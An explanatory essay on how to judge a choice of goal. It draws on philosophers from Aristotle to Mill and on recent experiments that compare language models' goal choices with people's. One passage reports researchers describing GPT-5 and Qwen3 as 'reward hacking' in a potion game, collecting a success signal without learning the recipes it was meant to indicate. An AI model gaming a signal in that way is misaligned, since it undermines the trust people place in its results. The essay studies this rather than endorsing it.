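# How to judge whether a choice of goal is good

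## Goals, choices and standards

A goal is a state of affairs that an agent sets out to bring about or maintain, such as a finished degree, a clean kitchen or a resting pulse below seventy. People choose some goals and have others, such as staying alive, without choosing them. Economists, psychologists, doctors and philosophers all judge the chosen ones, but they use different terms. One evaluator may call a choice of goal optimal, another intelligent and another healthy. It is usually a mistake to infer one of these from another, though it is easy to do because all three words are praise.

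The words "end" and "goal" are interchangeable, though philosophers tend to write "end". A target is the specific object or level at which someone sets a goal. For example, a person whose goal is fitness might set a target of two miles before breakfast.

Calling something a person's goal does not imply that it is good. The philosopher Schmidtz (2008), in *Choosing Ends*, defines ends descriptively, as the things people pursue, and asks separately whether they were right to adopt them. Separating the two questions in this order seems sensible, because if only worthwhile things counted as goals, nobody could have a bad one.

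### Choosing a goal and pursuing it

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) describes a madman whose strongest desire is to start a nuclear war. He knows that pressing a certain button is necessary and sufficient to start one, and he intends to press it. His desire, belief and intention fit together perfectly, so there is nothing wrong with how he pursues his goal, but the goal itself is monstrous.

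The opposite failure is more familiar. In *Instrumental Rationality*, an entry for the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Way considers someone who decides to give up smoking. Sensible steps would be to stop buying cigarettes and spend less time around smokers. A person who takes no steps has chosen a good goal but is pursuing it badly. Results alone are therefore poor evidence about a choice of goal, since an evaluator who looked only at results would rate the madman highly and the smoker poorly.

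David Hume made much the same distinction in the eighteenth century. *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, describes a person who sees a fruit at a distance and supposes it delicious when it is in fact unpleasant, which is an error about the object. The person may also choose a way of reaching the fruit that will not work, which is an error about the means. Either error can occur without the other, so correcting the means would not correct the mistake about the fruit.

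Judging the choice of a goal can't be fully separated from judging its pursuit, because how well someone will pursue a goal can bear on whether to choose it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes an example from Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter, in which an editor asks Professor Procrastinate to review a book. He ought to write the review, and he can't do so without accepting the commission, but if he accepts he will very probably never write it. Professor Dispatch gets the same request, but she would write the review if she accepted. Accepting looks like a fine choice for Dispatch but a doubtful one for Procrastinate. Benjamin Kiesewetter, however, argues that Procrastinate ought to accept and ought to write the review. An evaluator can take either view, but should say whether foreseeable bad pursuit counts against the choice.

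People's reasons for taking up a goal can also differ from their reasons for keeping at it. Schmidtz points out that a philosopher may write because he loves writing, but may have nurtured that love because it helped him get a university job. If asked today why he writes, he will truthfully say that he loves it, but his answer explains little about why he took up the goal. Schmidtz treats how often the two reasons coincide as an empirical question.

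### Final, instrumental and constitutive ends

Schmidtz distinguishes three kinds of end using the example of someone who wakes up wanting to go for a two-mile run. If she wants to run just for the sake of running, the run is a final end. If she runs to be healthy, it is an instrumental end, one that serves a further goal. If she wants some aerobic exercise, it is a constitutive end, because the run is itself the exercise rather than a means to it. Constitutive ends can also be parts of a larger whole, as playing one measure is part of playing a sonata.

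A goal can be of several kinds at once. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle holds that people choose honour, pleasure and virtue both for their own sake, since they would want them even if nothing else came of them, and for the sake of happiness.

What an evaluator needs to check depends on the kind of end. If the run is instrumental, the evaluator checks whether running improves this person's health. If it is constitutive, the evaluator checks whether two miles at her pace counts as aerobic exercise. Riding a stationary bicycle would also be exercise, so the runner can then compare the two on wear to her knees, time, and whether the noise will wake the neighbours.

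Passing this kind of test justifies an instrumental end only conditionally, because its worth depends on the end it serves. Way gives the example of a student who intends to pass a class and believes that cheating on the exam is the only way to do it. If intending an end were enough to make the necessary means right, the student could make cheating right by intending to pass. Many philosophers find that implausible. One common response is that "ought" carries over to the necessary means only from ends that a person ought to pursue. Even a worthwhile end does not justify every means to it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person ought to take a job in Alaska and could fly there, but the flight costs more than the job would pay, and a merchant ship will carry him for free.

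An evaluator can judge a goal by the further goal it serves, but this chain of reasons eventually ends. In *An enquiry concerning the principles of morals* (1751), Hume describes a man who exercises to keep his health and wants health because sickness is painful, but who can give no reason for hating pain. Aristotle had argued that such chains must end, because if people chose everything for the sake of something else, the process would go on to infinity and desire would be "empty and vain". This argument shows that each chain needs an end point, but not that all chains share the same one. Aristotle allows that there may be several final ends, but holds that happiness is the most final because nobody chooses it for the sake of anything else.

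A goal pursued for the sake of something else, such as jogging for health, can be judged by whether it serves that further goal. This test does not apply to a goal taken as a final end, because by definition its holder does not pursue it for anything further. That it serves no further goal is therefore no mark against it. Any justification for a final end must be of another kind, and philosophers disagree about whether reason can supply one. Meanwhile, to evaluate a final end at all, an evaluator needs a standard, meaning a stated criterion by which one choice of goal counts as better than another.

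### Facts about goals and verdicts on them

A descriptive claim is about how things are, and a normative claim is about how they ought to be or what there is reason to do. "Most new runners aim for a distance, not a time" is descriptive, while "New runners should aim for a distance" is normative. In *Practical Reason*, Wallace and Kiesewetter (2024) describe one version of this contrast, in which theoretical reflection explains what has happened and predicts what will happen, while practical reflection starts from the question of what one ought to do. They add that norms also apply to beliefs, since there are better and worse reasons for believing something, so the contrast is not simply one between thought and action.

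Hume observed that writers on morality make statements for some time about what is and is not the case, and then suddenly every sentence contains an "ought". He thought this change almost imperceptible but of the greatest importance. The "ought" expresses a new relation, and the writer needs to explain how it could follow from premises that contain no such relation.

The running example shows what is missing. From the fact that most new runners aim at a distance, nothing follows about what new runners should do. The conclusion follows if one adds that new runners should do what most new runners do. That extra premise is normative, and once it is written down it looks a good deal less obvious than it did while it was silent. (John Stuart Mill's step from what people desire to what is desirable, which G. E. Moore attacked, is the famous case of the same difficulty.)

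Facts still matter. If we accept that a runner ought to avoid injury, we can use injury statistics to decide much about which target she should set. Hume gave reason this role of finding out what tends to produce what. But he wrote that usefulness is only a tendency towards some end, and that if we did not care about the end, we would not care about the means. The evaluator has to state the normative premise openly so that other people can argue with it, but does not have to derive it from the facts.

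### What "optimal", "intelligent" and "healthy" claim

A goal is optimal if no available goal does better by a given objective, meaning the quantity to be maximised. If two goals tie for best, both are optimal. The word has no meaning without an objective. Way notes that flying may be the best way to get from London to Paris, but that a traveller may still have good reason to take a slower route that lets him visit friends. The flight is optimal by travel time, and the slower route may be optimal by how much he enjoys the trip. Once the objective is fixed, whether a goal is optimal is a descriptive question that one can in principle answer by measurement. Recommending the goal also requires the normative premise that this objective is the one to maximise.

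Calling a choice of goal "intelligent" credits the chooser with good reasoning or ability. This is different from saying that the choice turned out well, because someone can pick the best goal by luck, and a careful choice can be intelligent and still turn out badly.

In the *Metaphysics*, one of the works in *The Complete Aristotle*, Aristotle notes that people call something "healthy" if it preserves health, produces it, is a symptom of it or is capable of it. With goals, people are likely to confuse producing health with being a symptom of it. A convalescent's wish to run again may be an excellent sign, although running this week would put her back in bed. The productive sense is the useful one for judging a choice. In that sense, a healthy goal supports the chooser's functioning or her well-being, that is, how well her life goes for her.

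The three verdicts can differ even on an ordinary choice. For example, an amateur pianist has half an hour a day to practise in the six weeks before an exam, and she must decide whether to work on fast scales, on sight-reading or on a slow piece she already half knows. Her last two examiners criticised her scales, so she chooses scales. She doesn't know that the exam board has cut the marks for scales, because it hasn't announced the change yet. Six weeks on scales would now gain her three marks, compared with eight for sight-reading and two for the slow piece. She also has a sore forearm, which fast scales make worse.

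Verdicts on a choice of goal can conflict even when everyone uses the words correctly. Her choice was intelligent because she looked for evidence and followed it, but it was unhealthy and, judged by exam marks, not optimal. If she had drawn sight-reading out of a hat, the goal would have been optimal by the same objective, but the choice would not have been intelligent. Picking the slow piece out of habit would have been the healthy choice of the three, because it would have rested her arm and cheered her up, but it would have been the worst for her marks.

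### The blanks in any verdict

The claim "She chose a good goal" is incomplete until the evaluator says for whom the goal is good, compared with which options, over what period and based on what information.

Whether a goal is good depends partly on whose good we have in mind. Aristotle remarks that a doctor studies the health of a particular man more than health in general, because he heals individuals. Schmidtz imagines a woman, Kate, who loves playing jazz guitar for its own sake, but whose friends all find her playing intolerable. Her talents suit surgery and not the guitar, so by that measure surgery is the better goal for her, while the guitar would be better for a gifted guitarist who faints at the sight of blood. We can also ask whether a goal is good for people other than the chooser, since a madman's goal may suit him and still be bad for them.

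Wallace and Kiesewetter describe practical reason as typically concerned with which of a set of alternatives has the best support, or at least enough. The answer can therefore depend on which alternatives are in the set. Schmidtz considers a chess grandmaster who is as satisfied with his life as he can be, but partly because devotion to chess has withered his capacity to care about anything else. His choice seems beyond criticism when considered alone, but it may have left him with less to live for than other lives he might have led. Schmidtz is rightly cautious about criticizing real people in this way, and a footnote mentions the mathematician Paul Erdős, who had no job, home or hobbies and published around fifteen hundred papers.

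The options should also include what would have happened anyway. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case in which a doctor is certain to give a drug that will relieve a patient's pain. A second drug would neutralise the first, then combine with it to form a compound that also relieves the pain. Giving the second drug would help cause the relief, but there seems to be no reason to give it.

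Whether a goal is a good choice can depend on the period over which it is judged. Aristotle judged happiness over a complete life rather than a single day. A lifetime is far too long for judging an exam syllabus, but the pianist's choice does look different over ten years than over six weeks, since sight-reading may stay useful and a damaged forearm may keep causing trouble. The period also matters for the grandmaster, because he may have nothing else if he ever tires of chess.

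Whether a choice counts as good can depend on what information it is judged against. Suppose a woman wants a gin and tonic, and the bottle she takes for gin contains petrol. Mixing it with tonic makes sense given her beliefs, but she has no reason to do it given the facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this case to show that the relevant information could be the agent's own beliefs, the evidence available to her, the evidence of whoever is advising her, the evidence of whoever is assessing the advice, or all the relevant facts. Judgements of intelligence naturally go with the beliefs and evidence that the chooser had or could have got. Judgements of optimality can go with any of the five, so two evaluators can agree on everything that happened to the pianist and still report different optima. The goal that would have gained her the most marks was sight-reading if judged on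 all the facts, but scales if judged on the evidence she had when she chose.

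## What a match with human choices shows

One way to judge an agent's choice of goals without arguing about values is to compare it with people's choices. By this standard, an agent chooses well if it chooses the same goals as people, about as often as they do. Applying the standard requires only data on what people do, but justifying it requires a premise like "new runners should do what most new runners do", extended to every goal.

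The idea matters in practice because people increasingly ask language models to choose goals for them. These models are programs that learn to produce text from large amounts of existing text. In a recent experiment, people and models chose from the same goals.

### The potion task

*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compares 175 people with five language models on a game about alchemy. The player picks a potion to make and then adds ingredients, such as mushrooms or a horseshoe, to a flask one at a time. Each potion needs two or four ingredients in a fixed order. The flask fills if the order is right and stays empty otherwise. Four ingredients allow 4 × 3 = 12 two-ingredient sequences and 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 four-ingredient ones, so the longer recipes are harder to find by guessing. Some potions can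 also serve as ingredients for others.

The game has 188 trials in three phases. In the practice phase, the game assigns a potion on each trial. In the learning phase, players choose any of six potions on each trial and can repeat one as often as they like. These are the choices of goal that the experiment studies. In the final phase, a surprise test, the game assigns potions again but no longer shows whether the flask filled. The test covers the six potions and some unfamiliar tasks that players can only solve by inference.

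The human data came from an earlier study, which linked people's choices to learning progress, or how fast competence at a goal improves with practice. The models were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3 32B and Centaur, a model trained to imitate participants in psychology experiments. The researchers ran each model 50 times. People played on a screen, while the models received a written description of the game and a log of all their earlier trials. Centaur first came out in 2024 and the other four in 2025, and newer models may choose differently.

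The researchers recorded how often each player got a recipe right, and used several measures for the choice of goal. These included how often the player picked an easy two-ingredient potion and how often the player picked the same potion as on the previous trial. Another measure, entropy, shows how widely a player spread choices over the six potions. It is the sum of −*p* ln *p* over all six, where *p* is the share of choices that went to each potion. Entropy is 0 for a player who always picks the same potion and about 1.79 for a player who picks all six equally often. The researchers also counted how often players cycled repeatedly through the potions, and how often they tried recipes in a systematic order (first ingredient with second, first with third, and so on).

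Each measure then went through two statistical tests. The Mann–Whitney U test checks whether values in one group tend to be higher than in the other. The second test compares the whole distribution of values. For most measures this was the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which uses the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Comparing distributions matters because fifty identical runs could match the human average exactly but show none of the variation among 175 people.

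### How people and models chose

The table gives the main averages from Molinaro and colleagues.

| Measure | People | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3 32B | Centaur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct while learning | 40% | 70% | 87% | 7% | 68% | 26% |
| Correct at test, same six potions | 64% | 99% | 22% | 16% | 19% | 17% |
| Correct at test, unfamiliar tasks | 15% | 9% | 4% | 6% | 10% | 4% |
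| Chose a two-ingredient potion | 61% | 62% | 93% | 62% | 88% | 63% |
| Chose the same potion again | 54% | 53% | 93% | 93% | 94% | 35% |
| Entropy of choices | 1.67 | 1.51 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 1.41 |

People spread their choices widely, learned the recipes gradually and then tended to rehearse them in cycles. GPT-5 and Qwen3 mostly found one recipe and kept using it, so they scored better than people while they could choose the potion, but much worse once the game chose it. GPT-5's median score on the six potions was 17%, about what a player who knew one of the six recipes would get. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also kept choosing one potion, typically the first on the menu, but mostly didn't find its recipe.

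Gemini 2.5 Pro was the exception. It learned nearly all the recipes, and its preference for easy potions and its rate of repetition were statistically indistinguishable from people's. But it spread its choices less widely than people did, and its runs were more alike than different people's were. It also tried recipes in a systematic order less often, about 4 times per run, compared with 13 for people.

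An average can match human choices even if no individual run does. Claude chose the easy, two-ingredient potions 62% of the time on average, compared with 61% for people. However, the median across Claude's runs was 100%, and the standard deviation was 47 percentage points, compared with 14 for people. Most runs must have stuck to an easy potion or to a hard one, while most people mixed the two.

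The researchers also used all the measures together to find the person most similar to each model run. Every model was further from its nearest human than people were from their own nearest neighbours. Telling three of the models to reason step by step raised their learning scores, but GPT-5 then repeated its choices even more often, 98% of the time. Telling the models to act like a university student in a psychology study changed little, and replacing the potions with acrobatic moves or nonsense words did not help either. In an exploratory run, the newer GPT-5.4 played the original game through a web browser, as people had, and still differed from them on every measure except the menu position of its favourite potion. These results are strong evidence that these models do not choose goals as people do in this game.

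### Why the scores do not settle who chose better

It is harder to say whether the models chose worse, because their instructions for the potion game explained the rules but set no objective. Who did best depends on which objective is used to judge them. GPT-5 filled the most flasks while learning, and Gemini knew the six recipes best at the end. People had the highest average on the unfamiliar tasks, although Gemini and Qwen3 were not significantly behind.

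Molinaro and colleagues describe what GPT-5 and Qwen3 did as "reward hacking", which means collecting a signal of success without achieving what the signal is supposed to indicate. The label fits if filling flasks was supposed to indicate that the player was learning all the recipes. If the goal was only to fill flasks, GPT-5 did it well. The test was also a surprise, so a player could choose sensibly on the available information and still be unprepared for it. One can argue, as I think most teachers would, that learning several recipes is a wise precaution when the future is uncertain, but that argument doesn't depend on how humans played the game.

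The scores also mix the choice of a goal with its pursuit. In the acrobatic version of the game, Claude went on choosing as narrowly as before, with an entropy of 0.07 and a repetition rate of 96%. Yet its success while learning rose from 7% to 45%, because it searched for the right sequences more effectively. Gemini's high scores might likewise owe something to its complete log of past trials, which people did not have. A player with a perfect record may not need the systematic search that people use to spare their memories. (When the researchers cut the log down, the models did not start searching more systematically, so memory is not the whole explanation.)

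The researchers warn that matching human goal selection "is not always desirable", and they ran a second game in which it clearly isn't. Players fill fishing nets with crab, octopus or fish, one kind per net, and switching to another kind empties the net. Players are told to score as many points as possible, and each full net earns one point. Offers change over time, so a player sometimes does better by abandoning a half-full net. The researchers measured persistence by how much better the alternative had to be before a player was equally likely to stay or switch. An optimal player scores 0, but people averaged 3.17, which means they stuck with their goals for too long.

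Qwen3's score of 2.67 was statistically indistinguishable from people's, but it filled 34 nets on average, while people filled 39. It shared the human bias but was worse than people at picking the best alternative when it switched. Gemini also resembled people and filled about as many nets as they did. An optimal player would do worse in this game if it agreed more closely with people about when to give up.

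### Three calculations

The problem extends beyond potions and fish, and simple arithmetic shows what causes it. All the numbers in these calculations are invented.

A choice distribution is the proportion of times each available goal is chosen, either by a population or by one agent over many trials. A distributional match is close agreement between an agent's choice distribution and that of a human sample. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, measure this agreement by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two proportions for each option. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no option in common.

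**Popular goals and valuable goals.** Suppose 50% of people choose goal A, 30% choose B and 20% choose C, and that these goals are worth 2, 6 and 10 to anyone who chooses them. An agent that copies the proportions exactly has a distance of 0 from people. It earns what people earn on average:

0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × 6 + 0.2 × 10 = 4.8

An agent that always chooses A is closer to people than one that always chooses C. The A-chooser's distance from people is half of 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2, which is 0.5, and the C-chooser's is half of 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.8, which is 0.8. But the A-chooser earns 2, while the C-chooser earns 10. If A were worth 10 and C were worth 2, the distances would stay the same and the A-chooser would earn the most. A distance depends only on the proportions, so it can't reflect what the goals are worth.

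Other measures of distance have the same limitation. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compares models with opinion polls, where the answers often have an order, such as from "A great deal" to "Not at all". Suppose everyone in a poll answers "A great deal", one model always answers "A fair amount" and another always answers "Not at all". Total variation puts both models at the maximum distance of 1, although the first is plainly closer. The paper therefore uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far a model's answers would have to move along the scale to match the poll.

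If A, B and C lie in that order, with one step between neighbours, the Wasserstein distance from people is 0.7 for the A-chooser and 1.3 for the C-chooser. An agent that always chooses B is also at 0.7, although by total variation it was further from people than the A-chooser. So the choice of measure can affect which agent counts as most like people, but it has no bearing on which goal is worth most. People's choices might be evidence of value if there is reason to think people know what is good for them, but that would need a separate argument.

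**An agent can make each choice as often as people do, but at the wrong times.** Suppose people are rested half the time and injured the other half, and they train when rested and rest when injured. An agent that does the reverse also trains half the time, so the distance between its overall proportions and theirs is 0, even though it makes the wrong choice every time.

An evaluator can catch this by comparing choices separately for each condition, because the distance is then 1 in both. But to do so, she has to know enough about good training to recognize that injury matters and, say, the day of the week doesn't. Even a perfect match in every condition wouldn't rule out goals that are popular but worthless.

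Qi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *XChoice*, tried to compare the trade-offs behind choices, using the daily schedules of 4,307 Americans. They described each person to several language models and had them divide the person's day between work, leisure, sleep and personal care, and other activities. They then fitted the same formula separately to the human and model schedules. The formula relates each activity's share of the day to a weighted combination of characteristics such as age, earnings, race and marital status. Comparing the weights shows whether the models' schedules vary with these characteristics in the same way as the real ones.

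The models' weights often didn't match the human ones. A similarity of 1 would mean that the weights form the same pattern, and a negative value means that they tend to point in opposite directions. Claude 3.7 reached 0.78 for work, while Qwen 2.5 was below zero for all three activities compared. The weight on leisure for Black respondents was positive in the human data and negative for three of the models. These weights describe people's actual trade-offs only if the formula is roughly right. If it is, the method can detect an agent that gets the right totals for the wrong reasons. But an agent that passed would only have reproduced how Americans spend their time, including the choices they regret.

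**Advice in the right proportions.** Suppose goal A is right for 70% of people and B for the other 30%, and that an adviser can't tell who is who. An adviser who recommends A to a random 70% of clients and B to the rest matches the population perfectly. The recommendation is right when an A-person hears A or a B-person hears B:

0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58

An adviser who always recommends A is right 70% of the time, despite a distance of 0.3 from the population. More generally, if A is right for a share *p* of people, always recommending A beats matching by (1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1), which is positive whenever *p* is between one half and one.

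The random adviser has an advantage, since a B-person gets the right advice 30% of the time instead of never. But an adviser who could find out which clients are B-people would do best, because she would be right every time. Over many clients, her recommendations would therefore also match the population.

In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) compared six models with 100 people on steering a drone, sorting patients by urgency and investing money. People's attitudes to risk ranged from very cautious to very aggressive, while the models clustered in a narrow part of that range. The researchers argue that matching the full human range is essential for uses such as personalised clinical decision support and individual financial guidance. A narrow range could be a problem there, because a cautious saver and a bold one may need different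 plans. However, it would be no improvement if a model produced cautious and bold plans in the same proportions as people do but gave them to the wrong savers.

### Which people the agent matches

A match also depends on whose choices the evaluator collected. Santurkar and colleagues used 1,498 questions from American polls to compare nine models with 60 demographic groups. The models are now mostly of historical interest, but the point about measurement still applies. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, OpenAI's early model ada scored 0.81 with very conservative respondents and 0.79 with very liberal ones, so it matched the conservative respondents slightly better. The later text-davinci-003 scored 0.66 and 0.71, so it matched the liberal respondents better.

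It may not be possible to match everyone. The researchers point out that no distribution of answers on abortion can agree with both Democrats and Republicans, and that matching a group more closely might mean matching racist views. They conclude that agreement between models and people "depends on who it is measured against" and advise developers not to treat their measure as a score to maximise. Pooling the groups does not help much. If two groups are the same size, and everyone in one chooses A while everyone in the other chooses B, an agent that chooses each half the time matches the pooled sample exactly but is at a distance of 0.5 from each group.

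Experimental samples are often narrower than poll samples. To make models act like the original participants, the potion study gave them instructions describing an undergraduate earning course credit. How undergraduates spend an hour in a psychology experiment is worth knowing, but it gives little reason to expect a retired surgeon to organise her learning the same way, and even less reason to judge her choices worse if she doesn't.

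### Choosing unlike people and scoring higher

Models can depart from human choices without doing worse, which suggests that human choices are not the right standard. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared five models from 2024 and 2025 with 360 people on three standard psychological tasks. Many of the models' departures from human choices did not lower their scores, and some raised them. The tasks involved choosing between cards and bets, so the results are only indirect evidence about goals. Unlike the potion task, though, these tasks had explicit scores, and people earned more money for higher ones.

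One task has four decks of cards, two of which pay better in the long run. All five models outscored people. By the last ten rounds, people split their choices about evenly between the two better decks, while each model favoured one of them. Those two decks have the same expected payoff, so this difference doesn't affect the expected score, but it shows up clearly in a comparison of how often each deck was chosen.

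In another task, the player sees ten boxes, some red and some blue, and bets on the colour of the box that hides a coin. People bet cautiously when the boxes were split six to four, and more as the odds improved. OpenAI's o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 bet around 90% of their points whatever the odds, and they finished with the highest totals. Betting the maximum of 95% every time gives the highest expected score. Gemini 1.5 Pro bet less than people and scored less.

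Scoring higher than people doesn't show that the bold models chose better, unless someone can defend the score as the objective. At odds of six to four, a player who bets 95% each time and has one win and one loss is left with 1.95 × 0.05 = 0.0975 of the original points, less than a tenth. The expected score is still high because a few lucky runs end with enormous scores. Someone who cares about the typical result, or about avoiding ruin, has good reason to bet less. Li and colleagues also note that the maximum bet is not typical of healthy people, and that failing to adjust to risk is common in addiction and depression.

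Lu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, study a situation closer to how people choose goals in ordinary life. They asked 176 people to imagine a room containing various items and invent tasks to pass the time there. They gave the same exercise to the language model GPT-4o, and in one version they also gave it a
 particular participant's values and thinking style. When another person was in the room, 58% of the tasks that people invented involved more than one player, such as a pillow fight. The model proposed far fewer social tasks, and when it was given personal profiles, 74% of its tasks were mental or artistic. Relaxation and household activities made up 32% of the human tasks but at most 5% of the model's.

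This is a poor match by any distributional measure. But 75 raters who did not know where the tasks came from found the model's tasks more fun and more novel. The comparison was slightly uneven, because the raters saw every task that people had invented but only the first task from each of the model's matched runs. They also rated descriptions without playing the games, and an activity like a pillow fight may be more fun to do than to read about. Still, the model's tasks can match human choices poorly and also be more fun and novel, and someone looking for something new to do may well prefer them.

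### When the aim is to simulate people

A match with human choices is the right standard for one purpose, simulating people. A psychologist may want to try out an experiment on simulated participants before paying real ones. If real people hold on to a half-full fishing net for too long, the simulated ones should hold on to it for about as long. Whether the goals people choose are good doesn't matter here. By this standard, Gemini's 99% on the potion test is a defect, because it would lead the psychologist to expect nearly every participant to learn all six recipes, when the human average was 64%.

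Molinaro and colleagues point out that researchers increasingly use models to simulate human participants when piloting psychology experiments, and they treat the models' failure to match people as a reason for caution about doing so. Their study supports a firm conclusion about whether these models can stand in for people, but not about which player chose the better goals.

What counts as fidelity depends on what the simulation is for. To forecast how many people will join a gym, it may be enough to match the overall proportions. A study of how people react to injury needs simulated choices that match human choices in each condition, and a study of individuals needs simulated participants who each resemble a real person. The psychologist also has to decide which population she is simulating.

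It also matters whether the model has to describe a distribution or behave like a sample from it. Meister and colleagues asked models how particular groups would answer survey questions and how interested they would be in various books. When Claude 3 Opus, a model from 2024, stated the percentages directly, its average total variation distance from the real answers was 0.23. When it produced 30 individual answers instead, the distance rose to 0.33, only slightly better than the 0.36 from treating every answer as equally likely. Part of the gap between the two methods comes from using only 30 answers, since even a perfect sampler would be off by about 0.12. A researcher who needs individual answers could use a random number generator to draw them from the stated percentages.

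People who judge simulations have to avoid marking them down for human failings. In *HumanLLM*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained models to portray characters with psychological traits and biases, including unattractive ones. They had human experts and a language model judge 100 scenarios. The experts' overall ratings of how human the characters seemed averaged 85 out of 100, while the model judge's averaged 54. One character defensively blamed outsiders, which was the bias it was supposed to show, but the model judge gave it 5 out of 100, citing a lack of empathy.

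Wang and colleagues call this confusion "normative confounding", in which the judge mistakes kind and reasonable behaviour for realistic behaviour. They reduced it by replacing the overall rating with a checklist of specific questions, such as whether the character attributes failure to external factors, which left the judge less room to reward good character. The correlation between the model judge and the experts rose from 0.43 on the overall rating to about 0.9 on the checklist.

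People can also make the same mistake in reverse, by treating a high score for realism as a recommendation. The researchers say clearly that it isn't one, because a model that accurately portrays hostile or manipulative people may produce harmful material when it talks to real people. They recommend adding safeguards before anyone builds such a model into a consumer product.

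## When human judgement is evidence of a good goal

People's choices could be evidence about which goals are good, even though matching those choices is a poor general standard. In the same way, a high thermometer reading is evidence of illness, but being ill is not the same as having a high reading. There is a serious case for giving people's choices some authority, because an evaluator who ignored everything people want would have very little other evidence.

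### Mill's argument from desire

In *Of What Sort Of Proof The Principle Of Utility Is Susceptible*, a chapter of *Utilitarianism*, Mill argues that the only proof that an object is visible is that people see it, and the only proof that a sound is audible is that people hear it. In the same way, he thinks the "sole evidence" anyone can give that a thing is desirable is that people desire it.

In *Hedonism* (1903), a chapter of *Principia Ethica*, Moore quotes this passage and objects that "visible" means able to be seen, but "desirable" means what ought to be desired, just as "detestable" means what ought to be detested. That people want something proves only that it can be wanted, and people can want bad things.

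This objection would defeat Mill's argument if he had been defining "desirable" or deducing an "ought" from an "is". His defenders point out that he wrote "evidence", and that he denied that claims about ultimate ends could be proved in the ordinary sense. On their reading, he meant that we have to rely at some point on what people want to establish that a thing is worth wanting, just as we have to rely on somebody's eyesight to establish that a thing is visible. Eyesight sometimes misleads people, who correct it by looking again in better light, and desire could be fallible and correctable too.

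The defence supports Mill's claim that desire is evidence of worth, but it supports less well his claim that desire is the sole evidence. People can check their eyesight against touch and measurement, and physics explains why eyes respond to objects. We have no comparable explanation of why people would want what is worth wanting, except in simple cases such as thirst. Mill himself did not count every desire equally. To decide which of two pleasures was better, he relied on the preferences of people who had experienced both.

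### Considered judgements

Rules of reasoning raise the same problem as goals, since people have to justify them without arguing in a circle. In a reply to Elqayam and Evans's *Subtracting "ought" from "is"* (2011), Buckwalter and Stich trace an influential answer to the philosopher Nelson Goodman. He held that people justify rules and particular inferences by bringing them into agreement with each other. They amend a rule if it yields an inference they are unwilling to accept, and they reject an inference if it breaks a rule they are unwilling to amend. John Rawls applied this method to morality and called its end point reflective equilibrium.

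We can apply the method to goals. Suppose a piano teacher believes that people should always finish what they start, but also judges that a pupil with a sore forearm should give up fast scales. She can't keep both views. If she is more sure about the pupil, she changes the rule to allow stopping for an injury, then tests the new rule on other cases, such as a pupil who is just bored. Rawls gave weight only to considered judgements, which people make in conditions that favour good judgement, so what the teacher thinks while furious with the pupil would not count.

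In *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?* (1981), L. J. Cohen compared the study of reasoning to the study of grammar. A linguist works out a native speaker's competence, or grasp of grammar, from the sentences the speaker accepts. Cohen thought a psychologist could work out people's competence in reasoning by collecting the inferences they accept and finding the simplest rules that capture most of them. Someone using Goodman's method to work out how people *ought* to reason would do the same thing with the same inferences, so Cohen concluded that the two theories must coincide. Experiments could then catch people making slips, as a tired speaker garbles a sentence, but could not show that their underlying competence was faulty.

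If this argument carried over to goals, people's considered judgements about what is worth pursuing could not be fundamentally wrong. Buckwalter and Stich object that almost any set of rules could be in equilibrium for somebody. A gambler may believe that a run of losses makes a win more likely and feel, on reflection, that each of his bets makes sense. He is wrong even though his rules and judgements agree. Defenders of the argument could once reply that there was no evidence that people's basic ways of reasoning differ much. Buckwalter and Stich think later research weakens this reply, especially theories that people reason with two systems, one fast and intuitive and the other slower and partly learned from their culture. The reply was never very promising for goals, because people plainly differ about what is worth pursuing.

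Widely shared judgements may also be rules of thumb that people apply where they don't belong. Baron (1996), in *Norm-endorsement utilitarianism and the nature of utility*, gives the example of people who are reluctant to vaccinate a child because the vaccine can cause harm, even though it greatly reduces the overall chance of harm. The difference between acting and failing to act matters in many situations, but they may be misapplying it here. If so, adjusting a principle to fit their judgement would build the mistake into the principle. A defender of reflective equilibrium can answer that people may discard a judgement once they learn how it arose. That is a fair answer, but it means that a judgement has authority partly because it survives investigation, not just because people make it.

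### Inferring norms from behaviour

Some psychologists have tried to infer norms directly from experimental results. Elqayam and Evans use a puzzle to show what goes wrong. Four cards show A, G, 3 and 7, and the rule is that if a card has an A on one side, it has a 3 on the other. The task is to turn over only the cards needed to find out whether the rule is true. The correct answer in classical logic is A and 7, because only an A paired with something other than a 3 would break the rule. About 10% of people choose those two cards.

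Keith Stanovich noticed that people of higher cognitive ability were more likely to give the logical answer, and in 1999 he took this as a sign that logic was the right norm for the puzzle. Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater noticed that most people's choices make sense as a search for the most informative cards, and they concluded that the right norm was information gain. So the same puzzle yielded two norms, one from the ablest participants and one from the majority. Elqayam and Evans argue that evidence about behaviour can decide between two descriptions of how people think, but can't decide between two norms. (Stanovich and his collaborator Richard West later gave up this way of choosing norms.)

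The same thing would happen with goals. Which goals people choose depends on whom the evaluator asks, and deciding whose choices should count is already a normative judgement.

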